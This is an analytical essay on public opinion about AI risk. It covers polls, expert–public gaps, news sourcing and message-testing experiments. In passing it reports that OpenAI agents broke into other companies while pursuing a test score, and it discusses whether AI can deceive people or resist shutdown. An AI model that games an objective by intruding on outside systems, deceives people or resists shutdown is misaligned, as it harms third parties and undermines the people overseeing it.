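People worry more about others using AI to do harm than about AI acting by itself. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reported that most feared AI models would harm people on their own initiative, but that even more feared misuse. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52 percent chose harm by people using AI and 33 percent chose harm by autonomous AI agents. The 33 percent is perhaps lower than one might expect, because OpenAI had disclosed two months earlier that its agents had broken into other companies.

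An October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos shows the same order. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported that 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65 percent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Human extinction came last among the risks the article lists, at 33 percent.

Four findings in these polls share the figure of 73 percent, and readers may easily confuse them. It is the percentage who thought AI companies had done too little, the percentage who saw a high risk of hacking, and the percentage who were concerned about human survival. It is also the percentage in the Reuters/Ipsos poll who thought safe development mattered more than American leadership.

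### Why the figures on extinction differ so much

It seems odd that 73 percent of Americans are concerned about human survival but only 33 percent see a high risk of extinction. The share who would act on that fear may be lower still. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues.

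| What the poll asked, in paraphrase | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Which three events are most likely to cause human extinction? | 34% named AI | Existential Risk Observatory |
| How high is the risk that the growth of AI leads to human extinction? | 33% high risk | The Pulse of NH |
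| Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely | Jain |
| What are your two top issues? | 6% named AI | Jain |

Much of the difference comes from prompting. A prompted question names the risk and asks for a reaction, while an unprompted one leaves respondents to think of the risk themselves. In April 2023, 12 percent of the Observatory's participants thought of AI unprompted. Later that year, the research group Rethink Priorities showed Americans the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 percent agreed and 26 percent disagreed. The gap between 12 and 59 percent is too large to reflect only a few months of growing fear. The statement reminded people of a danger they hadn't been thinking about, and they could agree with it without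 giving anything up.

Prompting doesn't explain all the differences in the table, since the Observatory's unprompted 34 percent is slightly above two of the prompted figures. The Observatory asks people to assume that extinction could happen and to name causes. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million can still name AI, but would not tell ABC's pollsters that the risk is high.

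Quinnipiac's wording is much easier to agree with than either. An AI researcher who gives human extinction a 1 percent chance could honestly be "somewhat concerned" that AI could "potentially" threaten human survival, and so could someone who had never thought about it before the interview. Rethink Priorities found a smaller wording effect in April 2023, when it asked 2,444 US adults about a pause on some AI research. With its more neutral wording, 51 percent supported a pause, compared with 58 to 61 percent in earlier polling. In the same survey, 72 percent said they worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's possible effects.

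Jain's headline goes too far in saying these voters "don't care". Each voter could name only two issues, and someone who can't pay the rent will name the cost of living whatever she thinks about AI. The 6 percent does show that a politician who ignored AI in early June would have lost few votes over it.

### When the worry rose

Much of the rise in public worry about AI came before the summer of 2026. In April 2025, 44 percent of Americans polled by Quinnipiac said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share had risen to 55 percent by March 2026. In September, after the summer's incidents and the resignations, it was 53 percent.

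Views on the speed of AI development show no clear jump either. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63 percent for February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64 percent in the autumn. The two are not strictly comparable, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while AP-NORC's results include almost no such answers. YouGov (2026) had already found 71 percent saying "too fast" in May.

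Over a longer period, the rise looks partly like a return to earlier levels. Gallup (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026, but it had been 40 percent in 2023. Gallup's figure is far below Quinnipiac's, probably because Gallup also lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52 percent chose.

The Observatory's series rose between December 2025 and the latest survey, and Reuters/Ipsos recorded a small increase in negative views from August to September, within its margin of error. Events over the summer may have had more effect on which dangers people think of than on how many people are worried.

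### Experts are more hopeful than the public

In the largest direct comparison, the US public was more worried about AI than experts were, contrary to a common account in which worried experts try to alert an unworried public. The Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions in 2024 and published the results in 2025. Of the experts, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Among the public, 51 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of the experts.

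Experts and the public differ most on work and personal benefit. Among experts, 73 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 percent of the public. Three-quarters of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. Both groups may be right about their own prospects, since people who build AI are well placed to profit from it.

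Truck driving reverses the pattern. Pew found that 62 percent of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, but only 33 percent of the public did. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old driver from Minnesota quoted in the Los Angeles Times, agrees with the experts and can picture driverless trucks on the motorway around the clock. He also brought up the film *Terminator* when discussing the chance of AI turning on humanity.

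The public and the experts also agree on a good deal. Sixty-six percent of the public and 70 percent of the experts were highly concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information, and 55 percent of each group were highly concerned about bias in AI decisions. Slightly more than half of each group wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and both groups feared lax regulation more than excessive regulation.

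Pew drew its experts from authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, which also covered business, policy and ethics. It did not weight their answers, so the results depend on the make-up of the group. Among the experts, 63 percent of men but only 36 percent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50 percent instead of 56, still nearly three times the public's. Answers also varied by employer. Six in ten university experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those in private business.

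Pew asked about AI's overall effect, so its result does not mean that experts dismiss catastrophic risk. The survey also predates the incidents of 2026. It does show that the public is not complacent about AI in general and does not need experts to frighten it.

Even on extinction, the public doesn't seem less alarmed than AI researchers. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, Rethink Priorities reports that Americans' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction was 15 percent, compared with the 5 percent that AI researchers gave AI Impacts in 2023. The most common answer was about 1 percent, and an estimated 13 percent of people would choose exactly zero, but the median is much higher because the other answers are spread all the way up the scale. Some of the high answers probably reflect no view at all. The Existential Risk Observatory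 found that many people, when asked for a probability, would give one, sometimes a high one, even if they did not see AI as an extinction risk.

The gap between experts and the public exists outside the United States too. For *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate statements about what AI might do within ten years, from creating jobs to regarding humans as a threat. The public sample was German, according to PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*. Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. In their overall judgments, the experts gave risk a third as much weight as benefit, while the public gave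 it half as much.

In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed opinion research up to early 2025 and found that people in China and India were often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. They also warned that AI surveys badly under-represent the Global South. Statements about "the public" in this debate are usually about Americans, sometimes about Europeans, and rarely about most of the world's population.

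### Understanding is barely measured

Climate researchers test whether people know what experts think by asking them about scientists' views. Kotcher, Rosenthal and Maibach did this in November 2025 in a survey of 1,146 Americans for *Climate Change in the American Mind*. According to the National Center for Science Education's summary, also titled *Climate Change in the American Mind*, 58 percent correctly said that most scientists think global warming is happening, 20 percent thought scientists disagreed a lot, 3 percent thought most scientists denied it was happening, and 19 percent didn't know enough to say.

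No pollster appears to have asked an equivalent question about AI. Dreksler and colleagues used a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies, but still found a lack of good tracking studies and too little use of validated measures. The claim that the public misunderstands the expert debate rests mostly on impressions, though it may well be true. The closest polls ask how people regard AI scientists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* describes one such study, but it is about whether people trust AI researchers, not whether they know what those researchers believe.

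Some surveys test knowledge of AI itself, and the results are better than complaints about public ignorance suggest. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*) asked 2,519 US adults about hallucinations, which are false statements that AI systems present as facts. Only 46.6 percent had heard the word used this way. Yet 74.4 percent knew that an AI system can give a definitive answer that is wrong, and 67.6 percent rejected the idea that internet access stops AI from making things up. More than half had seen a convincing wrong answer themselves. People can evidently learn about this fault by using AI, even if they don't know the term for it.

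They were less sure about why it happens. Only about half rejected the claim that a well-written prompt will always get a true answer from an AI system. In the same survey, 41.5 percent agreed at least somewhat that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do, and about a third disagreed. Anyone who agrees with that statement will find it hard to follow the argument about loss of control. But the statement is ambiguous, since the OpenAI agents that broke into other companies were, in a sense, doing what people had told them to do, which was to pursue a test score.

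Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a broader test, in which the polling firm asked 2,000 US adults in the autumn of 2025 which tasks AI could already do and scored their answers out of 16. About 24 percent got at least 12 right, 61 percent got between 8 and 11, and 15 percent got fewer. Most people recognised that AI could recommend films and translate correctly, and that it could not run a successful company. Just under half recognised that it could deceive people, and fewer recognised that it could act to avoid being shut down.

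The high scorers were more worried. Among them, 79 percent saw possible human extinction as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of the low scorers. They were also keener on some of the benefits, with 91 percent saying that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 68 percent of the low scorers.

That could mean that knowledge leads to worry, but the link is partly a result of how the test was written. Two of its questions are whether AI can deceive people and whether it can resist being switched off. Respondents who already fear AI are likely to say yes to both and so score higher. Experts also disagree about how far present systems really deceive anyone, so a fair test of their debate can't count one side's answer as correct. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, published the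 survey and has an interest in the result.

People judged their own knowledge of AI badly. Those who called their knowledge advanced or expert resembled the low scorers in their views, and 46 percent supported unrestricted development of advanced AI. Surveys that ask people how much they know about AI may therefore measure confidence rather than knowledge.

In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) reported that 94 percent of Australians expect AI to meet the safety standards of aviation. Using expert forecasters' estimates, he calculated that AI is 4,000 times riskier than that, as if five large passenger jets crashed every day. The survey result can easily be mistaken for a measure of public knowledge, because "expect" has two meanings. Australians who believe AI is already as safe as flying are badly out of step with the forecasters, but those who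 mean that it ought to be may know the forecasts and find them unacceptable. Noetel's argument fits the second reading better. His multiplier is also as uncertain as the forecasts behind it, which experts dispute.

People's reasons for their views show more about their understanding than the percentages holding each view. Rethink Priorities asked people who rejected the one-sentence statement on extinction why they rejected it. Many said that other threats were more urgent, and 23.4 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Another 8.8 percent said that AI would stay under human control, and 5 percent said that it was not sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough to do harm. Some experts hold positions similar to the replies about urgency and human control. The reply about sentience misses the usual argument, which is about what a system does, whether or not it feels anything.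 Field asked AI experts about instrumental convergence and found gaps in their understanding too.

Pollsters could not measure understanding of the AI debate just by copying the climate question. "There is a lot of disagreement among scientists" is the wrong answer on climate but the right one on the chance that AI causes extinction, and someone who knew nothing about the subject might well choose it as a safe guess. A pollster would have to ask what the experts disagree about, or what share of them hold a given view, such as how many AI researchers in a hundred give extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance. The public's guesses could then be compared with AI Impacts' surveys, in which the number has ranged from about 38 to 51, depending on the wording.

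## Why the debate reaches the public distorted

Few people read AI research. Most learn about the expert debate from journalists, who rely on companies and a fairly small number of researchers, and the picture can change at each step. The public may hear far more about one view than its support among experts justifies, hear nothing about a kind of harm, or hear a probability without the question it answered. To blame this distortion for what the public believes, researchers have to show both that the picture is skewed and that the skew changes people's minds. Most research on AI has only tried to show that the picture is skewed.

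### Who speaks in the news

A reporter with a few hours and no training in computer science has to ask someone else what a new AI system can do. The company that built it has press officers, a prepared demonstration and an incentive to answer quickly. In 2018 the Reuters Institute, a centre for journalism research at Oxford, studied eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reported that nearly 60 percent of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives. The institute's later overview, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, reported that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

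More recent studies differ on the size of the imbalance. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) examined New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67 percent of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. The newspaper called industry people "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert", and it usually presented academics and campaigners as sceptics regardless of what they said. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, however, Lüders, Promies and colleagues found that scientists and businesspeople appeared almost equally often in ten German newspapers between November 2022 and April 2024. German readers got plenty of practical knowledge from people who build AI products, but much less independent explanation of how the technology works.

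The method of counting also affects how prominent each group appears. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker studied eight Swiss, German, British and American newspapers over the two years before ChatGPT. Human coders recorded who was interpreting AI for the reader. This was the journalist in 62.6 percent of cases, someone from business in 13.4 percent, a scientist in 11.5 percent and a politician in 3.2 percent. A computer program put politicians at 32.8 percent because it counted people the articles discussed as well as those who gave a view.

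*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) provides the best evidence that journalists' choice of sources matters. Coders judged whether each of 208 articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, from mid-2021 to mid-2022, put more weight on AI's benefits or its drawbacks. Benefits dominated in 71 percent of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 46 percent of those that also cited others, and 12 percent of those that cited nobody with a stake. University researchers counted as having a stake if they were developing the system.

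One objection is that an article's subject determines both its sources and its tone. A reporter writing about a new tool for detecting tumours will call its makers and probably write something positive, while one writing about a wrongful arrest will call the victim's lawyer. Journalists can also be critical without quoting a critic. In the New York Times, 38 percent of the articles that cited only people with a stake still emphasised costs, compared with 7 percent in the Wall Street Journal.

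The same study is evidence against the common complaint that newspapers hype AI. Vicsek and her colleagues found more disappointment than grand promises, and only five of the 208 articles mentioned mass job losses. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from 2020 to 2023 and also rejected the claim of systematic hype, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. They instead criticized journalists for treating AI's arrival as inevitable and giving too little room to people who oppose the way companies are introducing it, problems that a count of quotations would not detect.

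Even when journalists turn to scientists, they feature only a few. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites research on 30 years of British and American coverage in which the ten most cited AI scholars received 70 percent of the media space given to such experts. It also mentions that one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of 3,098 articles in four outlets over 11 years.

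A small group can easily be unrepresentative, as in Sweden. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examined 74 articles on AI in the Swedish press, 31 of them by academics. Those about long-term risk came mostly from people in mathematics, economics or philosophy, and none came from a computer scientist. AI Impacts' surveys suggest that AI researchers do worry about long-term risk, but someone who read only these articles might have concluded that computer scientists don't.

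### Different readers get different risks

American news readers also get different versions of the debate depending on the outlet's politics. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used an AI model to sort the harms reported in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Right-leaning U.S. outlets wrote about malicious use in 43.1 percent of their articles and about social, economic or environmental harm in 25.7 percent. The two shares were almost equal in left-leaning U.S. outlets, at 36.2 and 36.7 percent.

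Outlets with different politics could also mean different things by the same risk. On malicious use, right-leaning outlets warned of a government that would "make AI woke", while left-leaning outlets warned of AI that would spread extremist content. On the safety of AI systems, left-leaning outlets tended to write about chatbots with weak guardrails, while right-leaning outlets tended to write about extinction and loss of control over civilisation. Across all articles, the least covered category, at 9.3 percent, included overreliance on AI and loss of autonomy.

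These differences may reflect readers as much as editors, since outlets write for people who already share their concerns. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, so their sample leans towards free news. It also ends almost two years before the incidents of summer 2026. In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) studied two paywalled newspapers, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, and also found that social and economic effects were the most common subjects.

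### False balance and false consensus

Reporters learn to give both sides of a dispute, which misleads readers when nearly all the experts are on one side. Climate change is the standard example. *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, examined 636 articles on global warming in four leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002. It reported that just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that it is entirely natural.

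In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), the psychologist Derek Koehler tested how such balance affects readers. All participants saw how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one, even though they had also seen the counts.

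This diagnosis fits the AI debate badly, because on many questions there is no expert consensus. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, about half the researchers gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance, so a programme that gives equal time to people above and below that line is being accurate. An editor who learned from climate reporting to keep fringe views off the air would first have to decide which views are fringe, and could easily make the opposite error, false consensus, by presenting one half of the field as the whole. Editors still have to judge balance claim by claim, because most researchers agree that AI safety needs more research, and equal time for the other side on that question would mislead.

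Equal time can mislead even when experts are divided. Suppose a television debate pairs Yampolskiy, who is almost certain of an existential catastrophe, with LeCun, who all but rules it out. Even if the debate presents both views accurately, a viewer who splits the difference will arrive at about 50 percent, five times the median in AI Impacts' latest survey, and will not learn that most researchers' views fall between the two.

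There is little direct evidence that journalists prefer such pairings, though the idea is plausible. Barakat found a pattern of heroes and villains in the New York Times, such as Anthropic against OpenAI or humans against machines. But 49 percent of the articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied mentioned both AI's benefits and its costs, while giving more weight to one. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), which describes large-scale research on AI discourse as still fairly limited, cites an analysis that found four narratives in AI news: existential risk, enthusiasm for acceleration, immediate social harms and a balance of risks. The most direct test would be to compare the probabilities experts give in the news with those in expert surveys, but nobody appears to have done this.

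### Companies that warn and companies that doubt

Critics accuse AI companies both of exaggerating the danger and of playing it down. The first charge is that warnings are a form of marketing, and *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes how that could work. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which attracts customers and investors. Executives who raise the alarm get to dominate the discussion of regulation, and they can ask for rules on future systems while avoiding rules on those they sell now. Talk of extinction also draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. Academics and campaigners who talk about extinction may serve these interests without meaning to.

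The charge explains why a company might welcome such talk, but not why people talk this way. Many of the survey respondents who give high estimates work at universities and have no AI model to sell, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic before he gave his warning. A company can also profit from a warning that is true. A speaker's motive is a reason to check the claim, but the check has to rest on evidence about AI.

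Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, made the opposite charge early on, in two papers from 2018. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, he argued that companies could promote doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies had done with smoking and fossil fuel companies with global warming. A company would only need to make the question look unsettled, without proving that superintelligence was safe or impossible. This is easy when the subject really is uncertain and there are plenty of sincere sceptics to fund and promote.

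In the other paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Baum argued that false beliefs are hard to correct once they have spread, so preventing them matters more. He feared that misinformation would lead the people who might build superintelligence, and those who influence them, to make bad decisions. He drew heavily on research about climate misinformation, and his argument has the same weakness as the talk of false balance, because it is much harder to say what counts as misinformation about a technology that doesn't exist yet than about a warming trend that scientists have measured.

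In 2018, Baum thought scepticism about superintelligence was mostly honest intellectual debate, though some of it might be political. He did not claim that the campaign he described was already under way. His forecast has come only partly true. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement in 2023, a kind of warning that tobacco executives would have been unlikely to give about their own product. But companies can warn about AI's risks in general while resisting specific rules. TIME magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. The case against the tobacco companies rests on internal documents showing that they knew more than they admitted, and no comparable documents about AI seem to have come to light.

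Companies and investors also spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. This money may well change which laws pass without changing what voters believe about AI. Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's committee, whose 2024 advertisements mostly didn't mention cryptocurrency.

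### What the experts do themselves

Some of the confusion starts with the experts, who argue about when AGI will arrive without agreeing on what it is. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale on which ChatGPT already counted as "emerging AGI". When researchers in the Cybernews poll split over whether AGI already existed, some of them may have disagreed only about the word, but a newspaper reader has no way of knowing whether they disagreed about the definition or about what AI can do.

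Experts also present answers to one question as answers to another. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would be achieved. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5 percent said in more than 25 years and 25 percent said never. MIT Technology Review published his article as *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, but he had asked about timing, not danger. The AI researchers Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that they were worried.

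A probability of doom suits a headline because it is short and easy to compare with someone else's. The reasoning behind it is longer, harder to compare and sometimes thin. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. According to a summary by Human-IST, a research institute in Fribourg, the review found a fragmented literature with bold and often unsubstantiated claims, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. A journalist who looks in academic journals for the reasoning behind a number may therefore find very little. The review left out preprints and company reports, where much AI safety research first appears, so the best arguments may be elsewhere.

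Companies also hold much of the evidence privately. They see how a new model behaves months before anyone else and decide what to publish. For example, even Chan and colleagues had to take Anthropic's figure for AI's share of its research largely on trust. The public is even less able to assess such figures, and may reasonably discount a claim that nobody outside the company can check.

Openness would help, but it probably wouldn't end the disagreement. Marcus and LeCun already disagreed in 2017, when companies had far less to keep secret. People with access to the same company's models also reach different conclusions, as Hubinger and Amodei do at Anthropic.

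### Films, growth curves and death

Psychological explanations put the cause in the audience, and the most familiar one blames films. People who grew up watching films about killer robots may fear the wrong thing, or may dismiss every warning because it sounds like a film. Airlie Hilliard and two co-authors make the first argument in *Are the robots taking over?* (2024), linking films such as *I, Robot* to "mass hysteria" and citing the 2023 open letter as a result. They don't measure the influence of films, and the letter is odd evidence for it because many AI researchers signed it. Two of the three work at Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software and may benefit if customers are confident enough to adopt AI.

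Rethink Priorities has some evidence on the second argument. In 2023 it asked 1,101 US adults, recruited online, whether they agreed with the one-sentence extinction statement, then categorized the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed. Only about ten of them (2.9 percent) mentioned science fiction, and two said that AI has no physical body. Advocates who worry that talk of extinction sounds like science fiction may be focusing on the wrong objection, at least among people who reject the statement.

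The most common reason, given by 36 percent, was that other things mattered more. Many respondents objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and others brought up climate change, which the statement does not mention. Younger people gave this kind of answer more often than older people (43.3 percent compared with 27.8 percent). Someone could therefore reject the statement while believing that AI is very dangerous. Some of the apparent opposition to the experts' warning was to its wording.

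Another 21.6 percent said AI was not a threat yet. One respondent felt reassured because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably transcribe a text message. Many treated AI's present weakness as a reason not to worry now, without saying why there would be time to act later.

That is what one would expect from people who underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every six months. After three years it will be 64 times as long, but someone who expects each half-year to add the same amount as the first will predict only seven times as long. The mistake is well documented outside AI. In 2020 Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast showed in *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* that Americans tended to see the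 early spread of the virus as linear. Helping them avoid this error increased their support for social distancing.

With a virus, however, the experts agreed that early growth was exponential. AI experts disagree about whether AI progress will continue on such a curve, and whether society will feel it at the same rate. A person who says "not yet" might be bad at extrapolation, or might have the same doubts as Narayanan and Kapoor. The short written answers that Rethink Priorities collected don't show which.

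A third explanation is that people avoid thinking about death, and about everyone's death most of all. This comes from terror management theory, according to which people defend themselves against reminders of mortality by holding on to their existing beliefs. The experimental evidence for the theory is weaker than it used to look, because 21 laboratories in *Many Labs 4* repeated one of its classic experiments and failed to reproduce the effect. The explanation doesn't fit the polls very well either, since Americans readily tell Quinnipiac they are concerned about human survival, though they may avoid the thought otherwise.

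Rethink Priorities warns that the reasons people give may be rationalisations. This limits all of these findings, especially those about films and death, because people who avoid a frightening thought are unlikely to give that as their reason for disagreeing. The sample was also young, with a median age of 30 among those who disagreed, and Rethink Priorities did not weight it to match the population.

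### Measured effects and plausible ones

Researchers have measured an effect on what people believe for only two of these causes, false balance and the misjudging of exponential growth, and they measured neither on AI. Koehler's result on false balance probably also applies to AI questions on which experts mostly agree. The coronavirus result on exponential growth applies only if AI progress is exponential.

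Researchers have good evidence that news coverage with industry sources tends to be more positive, and that outlets with different politics stress different risks. They have not shown that this coverage changes readers' minds, and Vicsek and colleagues note that audiences rarely simply adopt a newspaper's view. It is plausible that undefined terms and bare probabilities do harm, and this would be easy to test. The claims about marketing, cultivated doubt and private evidence are supported only by motive and opportunity. The claims about films and fear of death have even less support.

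The polls are evidence against the idea that companies simply tell the public what to think. Pew found Americans far less hopeful about AI than the experts are, the opposite of what we would expect if upbeat industry sources shaped opinion. In the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, extinction ranked below hacking and job losses among people's fears, though it should be near the top if the companies' warnings were what frightened them.

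## What improves public understanding

A talk persuades people if they adopt the view the speaker is promoting, and informs them if they understand the expert debate better afterwards, whatever they conclude. One talk can do both, but researchers who only ask how worried people are before and after it will only detect persuasion. For example, people may leave much more frightened of AI and still not know why LeCun disagrees with Hinton.

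Researchers who test messages about AI have mostly measured concern or willingness to act, so their experiments are better evidence about persuasion than about understanding.

### The deficit model

Many efforts to educate the public are based on the deficit model, which assumes that people disagree with experts because they lack facts. If that is right, giving people the facts should bring their opinions into line with those of experts.

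Science communication researchers have criticised this assumption since the early 1990s, partly because it overlooks good reasons for distrust. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, British officials told sheep farmers in Cumbria that restrictions on selling their animals would last about three weeks. Some lasted for decades. The scientists had based their estimate on how radioactive caesium behaves in clay soil, but the soil of the fells is peaty. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they had lost trust in scientists who ignored what they knew about their own land, so more facts from the same scientists would not have helped much.

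Another criticism is that people fit facts to the views of their group. In 2012 Dan Kahan and colleagues reported in *Nature Climate Change* that the Americans with the most scientific literacy and numeracy were the most divided along cultural lines over climate change, and were not the most worried about it.

Learning about AI sometimes changes people's views of it. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a page of research summaries, describes an experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues in which people became more supportive of specific uses of AI in decision-making after learning about and discussing them. The researchers used a control group to separate the effect of the event from other influences. In Bryson Gillette's poll, however, the people who scored best on a test about AI were more worried, partly because of how the test was written.

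The deficit model fits AI even worse than it fits climate change, because experts on AI don't share a single opinion that a better-informed public could move towards. People lack facts about the debate, but there is no reason to assume that learning them would make the public as a whole either more worried or less worried.

### Events and messages

In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. Their paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, reports the effect on the 89 people, about half of those present, whose survey answers from before and after the event could be matched.

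The audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies go largely unimpeded rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Estimates shifted most among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them (60 percent) raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but two people are too few to support any explanation.

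The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the speaker was one of the study's two authors. The study also had no control group. The most useful control would have been a similar audience listening to a sceptic. If newcomers in that audience had moved towards the sceptic's view just as readily, the Harvard result would mostly show that newcomers move towards whoever is speaking.

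Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, the largest gain of any group. Kestin and Soares interpret the general rise in confidence as a sign of greater clarity, but someone who has just learned that experts are deeply divided might reasonably become less sure. After an hour with Soares, the audience's average estimate was further above that of AI researchers than before.

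Campaigners also want to know what gets people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Extinction ranked last overall and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

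This method ranks messages against each other, but it doesn't measure how many people would sign a petition, or whether even the winning message would persuade them to. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can greatly lower a theme's average. A line about an AI therapist that made the speaker "doubt what's even real anymore" pulled down the average for mental health, and extinction might have scored higher with better messages. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own prospects with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Concern about jobs may therefore not lead to much political action, even though that theme won the test.

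Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy organisations and say openly that they want to mobilise the public in favour of regulation. Part of their advice would make public understanding worse. They recommend vivid stories of present harm, such as a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, regardless of how common such cases are. They also explain that people judge how often something happens by how easily examples come to mind, so these stories can raise concern by making a harm seem more common than it is.

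Critics also object that extinction stories distract people from the harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five news items about AI as an existential threat, another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts differed only in content.

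The existential items made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. People still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms, and more likely to cause them, than an existential catastrophe. The second experiment suggested some distraction, as readers of the existential items rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such effect.

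Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that a few headlines about one risk do not make individual readers worry less about others. But the critics are also concerned about institutions. A parliamentary committee has limited time and must choose which risks to examine, and no experiment with headlines can show how it will choose.

### Consensus messaging on climate

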